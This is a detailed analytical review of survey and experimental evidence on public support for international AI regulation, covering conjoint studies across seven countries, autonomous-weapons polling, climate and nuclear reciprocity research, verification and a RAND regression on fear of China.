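Careless answers push every result towards 50%. Only about 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, ranging from 47% in India to 72% in South Africa, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. Respondents also chose the first proposal 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered more than whether it was international. This does not bias the comparison, because international proposals appeared equally often in both positions.

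Even attentive people answer inconsistently. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random noise. This noise can make people seem indifferent when they are not. Researchers can correct for it by giving respondents one task twice, according to projoint's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to software for such experiments.

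Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire did not repeat a task, so the error rate is unknown. If respondents picked the proposal they liked less in one choice out of five, the true figures would be about 54% for international rules and 68% for safety. Such errors could therefore hide a fairly strong preference for safety, but they are unlikely to hide a strong one for international rules.

The ratings suggest that many respondents saw little difference between the proposals. The lowest-rated combination, innovation rules developed by firms at the national level, still averaged about 4.5 out of 7, above the neutral midpoint of 4. The highest-rated, safety rules developed by governments at the international level, averaged about 4.8. Making a proposal international raised its rating by 0.06 points. Most people who chose a national proposal were probably not rejecting international rules, since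 they tended to like nearly all the proposals.

### Workplace, policing and warfare

The preference for safety was about the same in all three settings, but the preference for international rules was clearly strongest in warfare. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| Setting | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
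| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The 5-point gap in warfare means about 54% chose the international proposal when the other was national, compared with 51% in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the harm from military AI most obviously crosses borders. A government can decide how its own police use facial recognition, but its rules for drones don't restrict drones sent from abroad.

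The introduction to the warfare questions may have helped make international rules seem the natural answer to respondents, because it mentioned worries about arms races and about compliance with the international laws of war. The other two introductions mentioned nothing international. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this wording from that of the subject itself.

In the six-country experiment by Gallego and colleagues, respondents compared global agreements on different subjects, and agreements on user data were more popular than agreements on weapons. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents compared national and international rules on the same subject, so the two results can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. A person can care more about privacy than about drones and still think that drones are the problem that requires international cooperation. Lundgren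 and Tallberg also did not include user data among their settings.

Answers about whether rules should be national or international also depended on when people gave them. The gap in favour of international rules was 2.8 points larger when a setting came third than when it came first, a difference about as large as the overall effect. People may have come to favour international rules more as they thought about them, or they may have settled on a rule of thumb by the seventh choice. Because the settings appeared in random order, this does not explain the result for warfare. The effect of order suggests, however, that many respondents had no firm view when they started.

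### Five countries for international rules, China against

The overall average combines countries that leaned in opposite directions. In the table below, a negative number means respondents preferred the other version. The last column uses the same calculation as before.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national, with margin of error | Chose international when the two differed |
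|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 ± 3.1 | 56% |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 ± 2.8 | 55% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 ± 1.6 | 54% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 ± 1.3 | 54% |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 ± 2.9 | 53% |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 ± 1.3 | 50% |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 ± 1.3 | 46% |

The American result is nearly a tie, and the estimate is quite precise. Even at the top of the margin of error, Americans would have chosen the international proposal less than 52% of the time. This fits the Maryland survey, in which an international treaty and a new federal agency were about equally popular. Both studies suggest that, on average, making an AI rule international neither raises nor lowers Americans' support for it.

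A tie overall could still hide two groups with opposite preferences. In Gallup's survey, Democrats favored developing AI with a broad coalition far more than Republicans did. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people on the left and right rather than supporters of different parties, using questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's role in welfare. They found no real difference on any of the three features. A Republican could be on the right on all three questions and still disagree with other Republicans about the United Nations.

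Chinese respondents slightly preferred national rules. When one proposal was national and the other international, 46% chose the international one. This is compatible with the Melbourne survey, in which a clear majority of Chinese respondents agreed with international law. They seem to accept international rules but like national ones a little better. Their preference for national rules was strongest in warfare, where people in most other countries leaned most towards international rules. It might therefore be harder to win public support in China for an agreement on military AI than for one on AI at work.

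Political caution is a less obvious explanation here than it would be for answers to a direct question. The Chinese government says it wants global rules for AI, so national rules were not clearly the safer answer. Each choice also combined three features, so respondents never had to state a view on international rules openly. The preference for government authorities is easier to doubt. It was larger in China than in any other country, and few people there would feel comfortable telling a survey that companies should write the rules instead of the state.

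Lundgren and Tallberg compare the American and Chinese results with research on trade and the environment, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. The two countries with the leading AI companies have the most to lose from common rules. They can also regulate those companies at home, whereas a South African law has little effect on a laboratory in California or Beijing. This explanation is plausible, but two countries out of seven can't confirm it, especially since China and the United States differ from the other five in many other ways, including military power.

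### Who prefers international rules

Before the experiment, respondents rated how much they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Lundgren and Tallberg compared those who agreed with those who disagreed, leaving out people in the middle. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules to national ones, while those who disagreed showed almost no preference between the two.

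Surprisingly, the gap did not reverse, although someone who objects to giving up sovereignty might be expected to choose national rules whenever possible. One explanation is that the proposals did not threaten sovereignty, since "international level" could mean a voluntary standard. If so, the experiment shows how people with nationalist views react to the word "international" but is weak evidence of how they would react to foreign inspectors.

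Lundgren and Tallberg registered this prediction in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. But they could not assign internationalism at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Some respondents may also have chosen international proposals to stay consistent, since they had just agreed that countries should cooperate.

The main reason to use marginal means is to compare groups. The common alternative measures how much a feature raises support relative to a baseline version. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows that the choice of baseline can change the size and even the direction of an apparent difference between groups. This risk is small when each feature has two versions, because switching the baseline only reverses the sign. It is greater in Gallego and colleagues' experiment,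 where five different actors could lead an agreement.

Surprisingly, people with more confidence in the United Nations preferred international rules only slightly more strongly than others did. The proposals never mentioned the UN, so many respondents may not have had it in mind.

People who saw AI as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed less on whether rules should be national or international. Warnings about AI may therefore raise support for safety rules in general more than for international ones. That would be a problem for campaigners who hope fear of AI will lead people to demand a treaty. However, the experiment compared people who already held different views, and did not test whether changing those views would change their preferences.

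Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups' preferences between national and international rules differed by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Earlier research found that elites in most countries consider international organisations more legitimate than the public does. That gap may concern particular organisations more than international rules in general, or it may appear only among people in leadership positions, whereas this experiment also counts people such as well-paid dentists as elite.

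### What "international level" leaves out

Respondents who chose the international proposal were not told which countries would join, whether an agency would check compliance, or what their own country would have to give up. They could have understood it as a treaty with binding limits, a set of voluntary principles or, when technology firms developed the rules, an industry standard. An American could have pictured an agreement with Canada and Britain, and a German could have pictured the European Union.

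Lundgren and Tallberg kept the proposals simple so that people could compare them easily. Hypothetical proposals also avoid reactions to a particular government or text. The drawback is that the 3-point gap averages over whatever people imagined. If half of them pictured an agreement they liked and half one they disliked, both groups could have had strong views that don't show up in the average. Gallego and colleagues' more detailed proposals avoid some of this problem.

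Safety may also have won by so much because it is simpler to grasp. Respondents can imagine benefiting from "people's safety against AI harms", while "international level" describes an administrative arrangement. The level feature might have mattered more if the proposals had promised to stop other countries from building dangerous systems. The 12-point and 3-point differences are specific to these phrases, and other wordings could give a different ratio.

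The experiment also took place only once, more than half a year before the AI break-ins of summer 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people gain experience with AI, citing nuclear energy, where accidents have shifted opinion. If the link with perceived risk holds over time, the break-ins would have strengthened the preference for safety more than the preference for international rules.

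The samples came from the online panels of Dynata, the company that also supplied the Melbourne survey. Dynata used quotas for age, gender and education, and then weighted the answers. People with little schooling made up only 3% of the British sample, 4% of the South African and 5% of the Indian. To make up for this, a few respondents received very large weights, including one person in India who counted as much as 17 average respondents.

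Such weights make the results less precise. A standard approximation divides the sample size by one plus the variance of the weights. By this measure, the 2,060 Indian respondents are equivalent to about 310 equally weighted people, the 2,029 British respondents to about 440, and the 2,012 American respondents to about 1,910. This is why the margins of error for India, South Africa and the United Kingdom are more than twice as wide as the American one.

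Removing the weights left the results similar or slightly stronger, which suggests that the few people with very large weights didn't drive them. But this check can't show what people outside online panels think. The Indian sample, where 58% had higher education, is far from representative of the Indian population, though closer to it than the Melbourne sample.

### Are governments out of line with their publics?

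Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the dominant approaches to AI regulation are systematically misaligned with what citizens want. They describe the American approach as favouring innovation, self-regulation by companies and national rules, while the public's overall preference is the opposite on all three. In their account, China's approach matches the public's preference for government authority but differs on whether rules should be national or international and partly on their purpose, and the European Union's approach comes closest to what the public wants.

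The figures in the table are sums of the published estimates for each country, calculated to test this claim. Each figure is the predicted share of pairs in which respondents would choose that proposal over a randomly drawn alternative.

| Proposal | China | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international | 54% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Safety, government, national | 58% | 61% | 62% | 60% |
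| Innovation, government, national | 57% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Innovation, firms, national | 46% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

The claim holds for the United States mainly because Americans prefer rules aimed at safety. They would choose the combination that resembles their government's approach 40% of the time. Changing its purpose from innovation to safety would add about 17 points, while making it international would add less than half a point. On this measure, a US government that wrote strict safety rules would be about as well aligned with its public whether or not it signed a treaty.

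The claim is weak for China. Chinese respondents would choose innovation rules developed by the government at the national level 57% of the time, more often than the combination that was most popular across all seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg find that China's approach diverges from public preferences on the level at which rules are made because they compare it with the average of all respondents, including Brazilians and Germans. The Chinese public's own preferences are a more natural test of whether the government has lost touch with its citizens. Describing Chinese policy as national is also debatable, since Beijing has proposed global rules.

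There is a stronger case in the other countries that governments are out of line with the public on whether rules should be national or international, because people there did prefer international rules. But this preference had little effect on their choices, and the German and British governments already take part in several international arrangements on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also argue that policies out of line with the public may face resistance and lose trust. That is plausible for a government that ignores safety, but a 53% to 47% preference for international rules seems too weak to cause much resistance by itself.

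More usefully for treaty supporters, the first row of the table shows that safety rules agreed internationally by governments would beat the average alternative in all four countries. The same calculation gives 55% in India, 56% in Brazil and 59% in South Africa. This combination does well in China because governments would develop the rules, despite the rules being international, and in the United States because the rules are about safety. Two publics could both accept an agreement for different reasons, provided that its details did not put them off.

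## Whether support depends on rivals taking part, inspection and penalties

The clearest evidence that people's support for restraint on AI depends on what other countries do comes from a question about autonomous weapons. Gallup questioned 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48% opposed the United States developing such weapons and 39% supported it. If other nations developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it, and strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. The Axios headline mentions China, but Vigers and Lall describe the question as being about other nations in general.

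### What conditional restraint means for a treaty

Net opinion moved by 30 points, from 9 points against the weapons to 21 points in favour, but only a fairly small group changed their answers. Support rose by 14 points, so at least 14% of adults answered the second question differently. If few people moved the other way, roughly 85% kept the same position whatever other countries did.

This is evidence of conditional restraint, which is different from support for a treaty. Both questions were about what the United States should do on its own. Someone who would build the weapons after a rival did might want a treaty to stop rivals from building them. Someone else with the same answers might expect a rival to build them eventually and think a treaty would only delay the American response. And 39% wanted the weapons even without a rival's example, so a treaty would require them to give up something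 they already favour.

The result is more informative about what could happen once a treaty was in force. A credible report that a member had secretly built autonomous weapons would probably increase American support for building them, and a false report might have the same effect. People who believe that rivals are already building such weapons may change their minds without a report.

A mutual ban appears more popular than going without the weapons alone, based on a rough comparison of two surveys. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that 74% favoured a treaty banning the weapons in summer 2025. Among Gallup's respondents who had an opinion, 55% opposed American development of them. The 19-point gap is consistent with people caring whether other countries take part. But the Maryland respondents had also read a briefing and arguments, so other countries'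 participation may explain only part of the gap.

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that 49% of Americans supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, 21% supported developing and deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. Separately, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop such weapons to understand the technology and defend itself.

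Researching autonomous weapons without deploying them lets a country hold back while staying ready to follow a rival. Such research would also make a treaty harder to verify, because a laboratory studying these weapons to defend against them can look much like one preparing to build them.

Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for the same partner in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers AI use, trust and jobs but gives no new figure on weapons, so it is unclear whether the balance has changed since 2025.

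### Experiments on autonomous weapons

Gallup probably asked the same people both questions, so some may have changed their answer on the second because they thought they were expected to. Randomised experiments avoid this problem.

In a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons (Carpenter 2016, *How not to measure the public conscience*). In response, the political scientist Michael Horowitz ran some of the first experiments on public attitudes toward the weapons, which he describes in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Some respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than other weapons. Support for the weapons was significantly higher when they seemed more necessary.

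Horowitz later told students that people were also more supportive of the weapons after hearing that adversaries were already developing them, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. But those who read no extra information opposed the weapons, much as Carpenter's respondents had, which makes the results more believable.

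Carpenter objected that the experiments used only scenarios favourable to the weapons. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. None read that they were worse, because Carpenter's survey had already shown opposition and the aim was to test how firm that opposition was.

Carpenter and Horowitz were arguing about international law. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the public conscience, and campaigners had cited public revulsion as a reason to ban the weapons. Carpenter has a reasonable case for gauging the public conscience without first giving people a military justification. Horowitz's approach is more useful for predicting how a treaty debate would go, because opponents would certainly bring up rivals and soldiers' safety. Supporters would reply that a treaty stops rivals from building the weapons,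 but the experiments did not include that reply.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a newer American experiment, surveyed 2,500 people. Telling people that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for the weapons but did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

This is encouraging for treaty supporters because it suggests that people can want to keep up with a rival and still want limits. It also fits Zhang and Dafoe's finding that support for military investment and support for cooperation with China were almost unrelated. But the experiment could have missed a small effect. If it divided respondents evenly into three groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 5 points.

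The effect of allies is harder to explain. *AI on the Battlefield?* concludes that security concerns can override opposition to autonomous weapons, but British or Japanese ones do not threaten the United States. Some respondents may find a weapon more acceptable once friendly countries have it. If so, a ban among allies could slightly reduce American support for the weapons even if China stayed out.

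Support for using autonomous weapons seems to depend less on who the enemy is than on targeting risks. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support, but whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. The experiment concerned using the weapons rather than developing them, so it does not test reciprocity directly.

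*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how views of rivals relate to support for military AI. It reports a January 2026 survey that asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of these uses. So were people who saw greater risks in AI. The researchers had not expected this second result, and suggest that some people consider AI both dangerous and strategically necessary.

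Warnings about dangerous AI might lead some people to want their own military to have it, which would be awkward for campaigners. However, these findings are correlations. Fully autonomous lethal force was also the least popular of the six uses in every country, so a treaty that banned only this use would ban the one each public likes least.

### Varying the terms of an AI agreement

No published survey seems to have varied whether China joins an AI agreement, whether anyone can check compliance, or what happens to a country that breaks the agreement. The proposals that Lundgren and Tallberg tested specified none of these. The closest evidence comes from the six-country experiment by Gallego and colleagues, which described proposed agreements with 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries taking part. Broad participation affected people's choices more than any other feature varied in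 the experiment.

The number of countries in an agreement is a poor measure of whether rivals have made the same commitments. An agreement among 160 countries could leave out China, and one among 40 could include every country with a leading AI company. Respondents may have preferred large agreements because they seemed fairer or more effective, without thinking about any particular rival.

Some proposals named China or the United States as the country writing the agreement, which implies that the named country would join. Respondents in all six countries preferred that the United Nations lead. But a person could want China to obey the rules without wanting it to write them, so a low score for Chinese leadership would not mean that people want China left out.

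Proposals could include global, multilateral, domestic or no enforcement, and respondents preferred some enforcement to none. These options covered who would enforce an agreement, but not how anyone would detect a violation or what the penalty would be. The effects appear modest. The scales on the country charts run from 40% or 45% to about 55%, so probably no feature changed how often people chose a proposal by much more than 15 points.

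### Matching other countries' efforts on climate change

Researchers on climate policy have tested reciprocity much more thoroughly. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) begins with a 2009 poll in the United States and 12 European countries. Respondents said whether they wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if other countries did less, or only as much as other countries did. On average, 79% chose the first answer, and 76% of Americans did.

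In a World Bank poll in 16 countries, including China and India, respondents answered separate questions about what their country should do if others reached an agreement and if they did not. 86% wanted their country to act in both cases, and 4% in neither. Another 8% wanted it to act only if others did, and 3% wanted the reverse. The question about failed talks was whether the respondent's country would have "a responsibility" to act, which may have made yes the more comfortable answer. The first poll used more neutral wording and found nearly as many people with unconditional views.

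Tingley and Tomz then surveyed 708 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person considered five situations, ranging from most countries greatly increasing their fossil fuel use to most countries greatly reducing it, and chose what the United States should do in each. A score of 100 meant a large reduction in American use, and −100 meant a large increase.

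The average score was 53 when other countries kept their use at current levels, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. It did not fall when other countries increased their use. Of the American respondents, 55% gave the same answer in all five situations, 23% consistently matched other countries, and 5% consistently did the opposite. The sample leaned towards Democrats, and consistent matching was somewhat more common among Republicans, at 28%.

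A later study, *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022), found that other countries' participation does affect support. The researchers asked 6,000 adults in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. Half read that only their own country would introduce it, and half that other major economies would too. Among those who read nothing about how well the tax would work, support was 53% if the country acted alone and 59% if others joined in.

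These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A 6-point rise means at least 6% of people responded to what other countries did, but the rest could all have unconditional views. Individual answers in the 2013 study show even more matching of other countries' actions. When other countries moved from no change to small cuts, 22% of respondents wanted the United States to do more and 3% wanted it to do less. Tingley and Tomz emphasise the large group whose views never change, while Bechtel and colleagues emphasise the change in the average, which can decide whether a policy has a majority.

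The reason for the 6-point rise is less clear. Respondents who thought of several countries acting together expected larger environmental benefits and a fairer division of the costs. To separate these reasons, the researchers told some people how well experts expected the tax to work. Among those told it would prevent most of the damage from climate change, support still rose from 57% to 62% when other countries joined. Among those told it would prevent only a little, other countries' participation made almost no difference. The second result suggests that participation matters because it makes a policy more effective, but the first does not fit that explanation.

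Concern about paying alone does not explain much either. In a separate experiment that also covered the United States, Bechtel and colleagues varied the costs of climate policies at home and abroad. High household costs at home reduced support by 17 points compared with low ones. High costs in other countries also reduced support, by about a third as much, although people who insisted on equal sacrifice would be unlikely to object to others paying more.

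### Sanctions and the design of climate agreements

Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, used a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to test how the terms of an agreement affect support for it. Support was higher for agreements that cost less, shared costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on those that missed their targets. In the United States, a combination of improvements raised support from 29% to 47%, still short of a majority.

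Tingley and Tomz reanalysed earlier data from this project and found no sign that people wanted broad participation more when an agreement would cost them more. If people mainly feared that other countries would take advantage of their sacrifice, they should have cared more about participation as the sacrifice grew. A simpler explanation is that people think it takes many countries to solve a global problem.

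People are much more willing to punish a violator than to copy it. Tingley and Tomz asked 708 respondents how the United States should respond to a trading partner that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used far more, and let them choose more than one response. About half read that the country had only said it would cut back, and the others read that it had signed a treaty.

| The United States should | No treaty | Treaty |
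|---|---|---|
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Take no action | 19% | 11% |
| Use more fossil fuels itself | 3% | 2% |
| Take military action | 2% | 3% |

The treaty increased support for ending trade by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Approval polls don't measure this benefit of treaties. Even without a court, an agreement may make voters more willing to support a government that responds to cheating.

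The hypothetical violator was always a foreign country, but an AI agreement with penalties would apply to the United States too. People who are willing to punish other countries may feel differently about penalties on their own. The sanctions in Bechtel and Scheve's study could apply to any member, including the respondent's own country, which may be why small sanctions were popular.

### Nuclear arms control

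Nuclear weapons resemble military AI more than fossil fuels do, but experiments that vary the terms of nuclear agreements seem to be rarer. Surveys often explain verification to every respondent instead. In the questionnaire for *Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (2019), CISSM at the University of Maryland told respondents that countries without nuclear weapons had promised not to develop them and had accepted international monitoring of their civilian nuclear programmes. This helps people give an informed answer but does not show how much the monitoring affects their support.

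The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows that people can support an agreement their rivals have not joined. The Hill cites a scholarly survey from 2020 in which about 75% of the Japanese public wanted their country to sign and ratify the treaty, and 17.7% opposed this. No nuclear-armed country has joined, including Japan's neighbours China, Russia and North Korea.

Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for protection but has none of its own to give up. It therefore resembles a country without a leading AI company more than the United States does. People in such countries might support AI limits without insisting that China or the United States accept them first, because their own countries would have little to give up.

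Conditional restraint may also lead people to hold views that look contradictory. Rodriguez and Herzog discuss research in which the same Western publics support nuclear strikes and want to abolish nuclear arsenals. They argue that the same person can reason both strategically and morally. Similarly, someone could want a ban on autonomous weapons but want the United States to have them until the ban takes effect.

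### Whether AI would work like climate or like weapons

Americans did not want to pollute more in response to foreign pollution, but Gallup found that foreign development of autonomous weapons made them want to develop the weapons too. The difference makes sense because a country may feel it needs drones to defend itself against a neighbour's drones, while a neighbour's coal plant does not make its own more useful.

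Public support for a treaty on advanced AI may or may not depend on rivals taking part. If people see powerful AI mainly as a danger to everyone, including the country that builds it, a rival's recklessness gives them no reason to be reckless themselves. The majority for stricter rules in Change Research's April 2026 poll fits this view. If people see AI mainly as a source of power over others, they will probably respond as they do to weapons. Goddard reports a split in Politico's September poll, which suggests that the public has not settled on either view.

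Compliance is also harder to check for an AI agreement than for a climate agreement. Other countries can estimate a nation's emissions fairly well from its fuel use. A new coal plant is hard to hide, and inspectors who find an illegal one can have it shut down. But a company can store a trained AI model on a few drives and copy it, so inspectors who find an illegal model may never know whether they have found every copy.

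Nuclear inspections in China are a more hopeful precedent. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts inspections there under treaty, alongside two Chinese bodies in ministries led by the Communist Party. The post acknowledges that Chinese regulators often lack independence but argues that competence and transparency are achievable.

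Few Americans trust China to regulate AI, so inspections that depended on Chinese officials could seem worthless to voters even if they satisfied experts.

Cheating might also pay much faster. A country gains by cheating when

*g* × *t* > *q* × *P*

where *g* is what it gains per month, *t* is the number of months before others notice, *P* is the cost of the penalty and *q* is the probability that others impose it. Suppose that, on some common scale, cheating is worth 1 a month, detection takes six months and the penalty costs 20. Cheating then pays only if the chance of punishment is below 30%. If a month of secret AI development is worth 3, cheating pays unless that chance is at least 90%.

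Public opinion affects *q*, because a government is more likely to impose costly sanctions if voters support them. A 14-point increase in support for sanctions could be enough to deter a country from breaking a climate agreement but too little to deter it from breaking an AI agreement. The formula also assumes that the gains from cheating stop once other countries notice, but a country that had used the six months to build a more capable AI system might keep its advantage after the penalty began.

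Penalties pose another problem for the United States. Cutting off advanced chips would be an obvious response to Chinese cheating, but the United States cannot threaten to cut off chips it already refuses to sell. To make the threat useful, an agreement might first have to allow more chip sales, while most Americans want to ban sales of sensitive technology to China.

### Whether respondents can judge verification

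Adding inspectors to a survey question would show how people react to the idea of inspection, which may have little to do with whether the inspections would work. In *AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Fathom, about 86% of Americans rated trust and verification as important even when the question mentioned that verification could slow innovation. Fathom asked about priorities for governing AI in the United States, so the figure does not measure support for inspections between countries. It does suggest that people like the word "verification", but they may have quite different procedures in mind, or no procedure at all.

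Most people also know little about existing arms control. In a July 2026 poll of 1,559 American adults by YouGov (2026), 77% correctly identified the United States as having nuclear weapons, 67% identified China and 33% identified France. People who do not know which countries have nuclear weapons are unlikely to know how inspectors count them, let alone how inspectors might check what a data centre is computing.

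Opinions based on so little knowledge can change easily. IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation, cites work by Todd Sechser and Abigail Post suggesting that small amounts of new information can sway public support for nuclear weapons. An experiment that described AI inspections in one favourable sentence might therefore find a large rise in support that would disappear once an opponent mentioned hidden copies of a model.

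Voters may form views on inspections without understanding how they work. Jungherr and colleagues argue that people rarely judge military AI on technical grounds and instead rely on shortcuts, such as their general view of AI or of military force. For verification, the likely shortcuts are whether people trust the inspectors and whether politicians they like call the system adequate. Ronald Reagan used the slogan "trust, but verify" to win support for arms control from sceptical Americans, few of whom had probably studied the inspection rules. A survey experiment could test such shortcuts by varying both whether an agreement includes inspections and who vouches for them.

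## Nationalism, sovereignty and fear of China as predictors

Jungherr and colleagues calculate that differences between their nine countries account for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, so most of the disagreement is between people in the same country. Researchers therefore look for characteristics that predict a person's answer, whether or not they cause it. So far, nationalism and fear of China predict opinion on international AI agreements less well than one might expect. Americans who worry about Chinese leadership in AI are more inclined to let their own government run the most capable systems, but not clearly less inclined to choose a multinational partnership.

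### Three attitudes that can point different ways

Nationalism is the belief that one's own nation is better than others, or that its interests should come before theirs. Isolationism is the wish to keep one's country out of world affairs. Concern for sovereignty is reluctance to let anyone outside the country make decisions that bind it. These attitudes often go together, but a person can hold one without the others. A nationalist may want the country to dominate the world rather than withdraw from it, and a Norwegian who opposes joining the European Union may be happy to send peacekeepers abroad.

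| Attitude | Typical survey question | Reason to want an AI treaty | Reason to oppose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalism | Should the country follow its own interests even if this leads to conflict with others? | It would hold back a rival | It would hold back the country's own companies |
| Isolationism | Should the country take an active part in world affairs or stay out? | It might end an arms race that could lead to war | It creates lasting obligations to other countries |
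| Concern for sovereignty | Should international bodies have the right to enforce solutions to some problems? | It might stop a foreign power from using AI to dominate the country | It could let foreigners inspect data centres |

Concern about sovereignty does not always mean opposition to arms limits. In 1919 and 1920 the US Senate refused to join the League of Nations, largely because of worries about sovereignty. Senator William Borah, one of the League's fiercest opponents, then called for a naval agreement with Britain and Japan. In 1922 the Senate voted 74 to 1 for a treaty that capped the battleship fleets of five powers, with no international body to supervise it. Voters who think like Borah might accept a cap on both American and Chinese AI but reject a global AI agency. However, without inspectors, a cap on AI would be far easier to evade than the cap on battleships was.

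Nationalists may also accept some foreign authorities, as Pew Research Center found with European populist voters who trusted the United States on AI.

Some surveys measure the opposite attitude, internationalism. *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (Hope and Damluji, 2026) describes a yearly Ipsos poll of over 22,000 people in 31 countries. Respondents rate three statements: that they feel more like citizens of the world than of their own country, that they want their taxes to go towards global problems, and that international institutions should be able to enforce solutions on issues like the environment. Agreement with all three rose in 2026, across every generation, income group and level of education.

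None of the statements mentions AI, and only the one about enforcement deals directly with sovereignty. A nationalist could agree with that statement, and someone who feels like a citizen of the world might disagree because they don't trust any existing institution with such powers. The rise is a little surprising, because Pew found that the United Nations became less popular in the same year. People may want international enforcement in principle while thinking less of the organisation most likely to provide it.

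Two experiments on AI rules measured nationalism or attitudes to sovereignty. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people willing to give up some sovereignty in order to cooperate had a stronger preference for international rules. Gallego and colleagues compared nationalists with non-nationalists in six countries, but they name only highly educated and young people as somewhat more favourable to global AI governance, so the gap between nationalists and others was probably not large.

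Gallego and colleagues had also thought that some populations might dislike strong enforcement because they were reluctant to give up sovereignty. Respondents preferred some enforcement overall, which suggests that the average respondent values an agreement with consequences more than they worry about sovereignty. This result does not show how people with strong worries about sovereignty reacted.

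No published survey appears to have measured both isolationism and support for an AI treaty in the same people. Isolationists would be worth surveying because they might see an AI treaty as a way to avoid conflict with China.

### What fear of China predicts in the RAND survey

The most detailed American evidence is a regression by Sargent and colleagues. RAND asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, and the regression estimates how their answers vary with each of six characteristics while holding the others constant. Three are ratings of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, the importance of American leadership and the importance of monitoring the most capable systems. The other three are sex, generation and household income.

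Because respondents chose from a list, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model, which compares each answer with a baseline answer, in this case "none of the above". For the US government, the model has the form

ln(*number choosing the US government* / *number choosing "none of the above"*) = constant + 0.135 × *concern about China* + the other terms

The ratio in brackets is the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern multiplies these odds by e^0.135, or about 1.14, so moving from 0 to 10 multiplies them by e^1.35, or about 3.9. If, among people with no concern, 10 chose the US government for every 40 who chose "none of the above", the model would predict about 39 for every 40 among otherwise similar people with the highest concern.

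The table gives the coefficients for the four main options. The number in brackets is the effect of ten points on the odds, and "n.s." means "not statistically significant".

| Rating | US government | Private firms | Public-private partnership | Multinational partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about Chinese leadership | 0.135 (×3.9) | 0.108 (×2.9) | 0.044 (n.s.) | −0.046 (n.s.) |
| Importance of US leadership | 0.231 (×10.1) | 0.172 (×5.6) | 0.250 (×12.2) | 0.162 (×5.1) |
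| Importance of monitoring | 0.111 (×3.0) | −0.097 (×0.4) | 0.023 (n.s.) | 0.208 (×8.0) |

Most Americans' ratings are closer together than the maximum of ten points. Nearly three-quarters rated their concern about China at 6 or more. The odds of choosing the US government are about 70% higher at a rating of 10 than at a rating of 6.

People more worried about China leaned towards American institutions, both public and private, perhaps because they wanted a strong competitor to China and did not much mind who ran it. The coefficient for a multinational partnership is slightly negative, so fear of China may slightly reduce support for one, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

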